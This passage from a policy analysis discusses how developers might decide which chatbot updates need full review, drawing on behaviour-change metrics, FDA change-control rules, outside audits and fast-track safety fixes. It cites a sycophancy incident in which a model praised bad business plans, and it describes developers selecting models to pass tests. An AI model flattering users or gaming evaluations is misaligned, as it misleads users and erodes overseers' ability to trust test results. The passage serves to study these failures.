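### Reviews triggered by changes in behaviour

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o incident that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". No company can give every edit a full review, so developers need a way to decide which edits need one. Scope gaps arise when that decision depends on a model's name or its dangerous capabilities. A developer could instead measure how much each update changes the chatbot's behaviour, and fully review any update that changes it enough.

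*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is how version t handles a request x, for example by answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. If two versions handle 30 out of 1,000 requests differently, D is 3 per cent. Staff should inspect those requests, though a change isn't necessarily bad. D alone would have missed the problem with HH, because a version that praises a bad business plan and one that criticises it both count as answering. *RADE* recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct.

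Usama and Qadir propose a stricter method. Before training, the developer declares which subjects the update should affect and publishes a coded record of that choice, so that the choice can't be altered later. It then compares the old and new versions on everything else. In one experiment, an update meant to improve a model's answers about medicine also changed 9.9 per cent of its answers on other subjects, while rerunning the unchanged model changed only 0.7 per cent. Accuracy on those other subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a developer that checked only accuracy would have missed how many answers had changed.

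Training the new model to keep the old one's answers to ordinary questions reduced these side effects. The developer could then check a few hundred to a few thousand questions to confirm that an update had changed no more than 5 per cent of answers outside the declared subjects. But these changes can add up, and after five such updates, up to a quarter of those answers could differ from the original model's.

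This method doesn't yet work for ordinary chatbot conversations. Most of the experiments used multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of the unchanged model's replies, and no update passed the test. Even a steadier test would have trouble with a new personality, which is supposed to affect every subject. If the developer declares that an update may change everything, there is nothing outside the declared area for the test to check.

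A developer could avoid both problems by measuring specific behaviours, such as the share of bad plans that the chatbot endorses. That share varies much less between runs than the wording of each reply. If it rose or fell by more than 3 percentage points, the update would get a full review, whether the developer had retrained the model or changed a single line in the system prompt.

The FDA's trigger for a new filing combines judgement with testing. A manufacturer first assesses whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. If it decides not to file but routine tests then give unexpected results, it should reconsider that decision.

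The FDA can also approve some updates in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer of AI software describes the changes it plans, how it will test them and what effects they might have. The FDA reviews the plan once and doesn't need a new filing for each change it covers. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new filing (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A chatbot developer could use a similar plan for routine changes such as adding fresher data, but a plan for making the chatbot's personality more likeable would be harder to write.

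There is little evidence of how many harmful updates the FDA's rules have prevented. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that researchers didn't even know how often manufacturers were updating their AI devices.

### Periodic outside audits

An outside auditor can look for harms that the developer's own tests leave out. In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had not arranged an independent check of its fixes for sycophancy. The public would have learned from such a check whether the new tests worked and what score could stop a launch.

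A single audit soon goes out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that harmful behaviour in GPT-5 was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August 2025, but roughly a tenth as common in October. Auditors also need to test the version the public uses, not only the API.

Periodic audits are better suited to slow harm than to a three-day failure like HH. Anderson and colleagues argue that tests of single conversations miss harm from many small nudges, such as growing reliance on the chatbot or increasingly fixed beliefs. Auditors don't have to meet a launch deadline, so they could follow users for months, but they would usually find a problem after it had reached the public. Their findings could prevent a later bad launch if the developer had to add a test for each new harm they found, but there is no public record of this happening with a consumer chatbot.

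### What review costs

Too much review can encourage companies to make fewer, larger changes. If every release takes two weeks to review, a developer has a good reason to combine ten small changes into one release. If that release goes wrong, it's harder to tell which change was responsible, as OpenAI found with HH. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

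Medical device companies made a similar complaint about the burden in 2011, when the FDA proposed new guidance on when a changed device needed a new filing. The companies warned that the number of filings would soar. Congress forced the agency to withdraw the draft the next year, according to Sidley (2017), so the warning was never tested. A chatbot developer can reduce the burden by automating most tests and saving full reviews for updates that change behaviour significantly.

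Tests also become less useful when developers train or choose models to pass them. Suppose a company builds 20 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each one's test score by about 2 points. If the company picks the version with the highest score, that score will be nearly 4 points too high on average because of luck. That could hide a real loss of 2 or 3 points. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends evaluating a new version separately from the scores used to select it.

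*RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of questions, which makes versions easy to compare, and a fresh set, which is harder to train for. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) warns that if the fresh questions come from the same source as new training data, a model may overfit, or learn the peculiarities of that data, so the questions should come from a different source. The developer should also keep the baseline version available and test it on the fresh questions, so that lower scores caused by harder questions aren't mistaken for a decline in the model.

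#### Fast fixes and full review

The most serious drawback of review is that it can delay safety improvements. If the FDA's approach applied to chatbots, an update like OpenAI's October 2025 fix would probably need a new filing, because the agency treats changes meant to reduce a known risk as significant.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and a fix would cut that to 300. Holding the fix back for a two-week review would allow 9,800 dangerous answers that it could have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the fix has a hidden fault, which would cause 2,000 extra dangerous answers a day until the review found it two weeks later. The expected harm from releasing the fix immediately is 0.05 × 2,000 × 14, or 1,400 dangerous answers. On these figures, the company should release the fix first and complete the review afterwards. If the update were only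 meant to make the chatbot wittier, the same risk would be a good reason to wait.

A fast route could let a developer release an urgent fix after a few hours of essential tests, starting with a small share of users. The developer would then have to complete a full review within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, or withdraw the fix. The rules should require the developer to name the harm it is fixing and forbid it from adding unrelated changes, because otherwise it could describe almost any update as a safety improvement.

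The FDA usually doesn't require a new filing if a change only strengthens a device's cybersecurity or returns the device to the specifications the agency last cleared. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a return to the last fully reviewed version, which should be the quickest option in an emergency. OpenAI replaced HH by restoring GG, but GG didn't meet that standard because it had never passed a sycophancy test.
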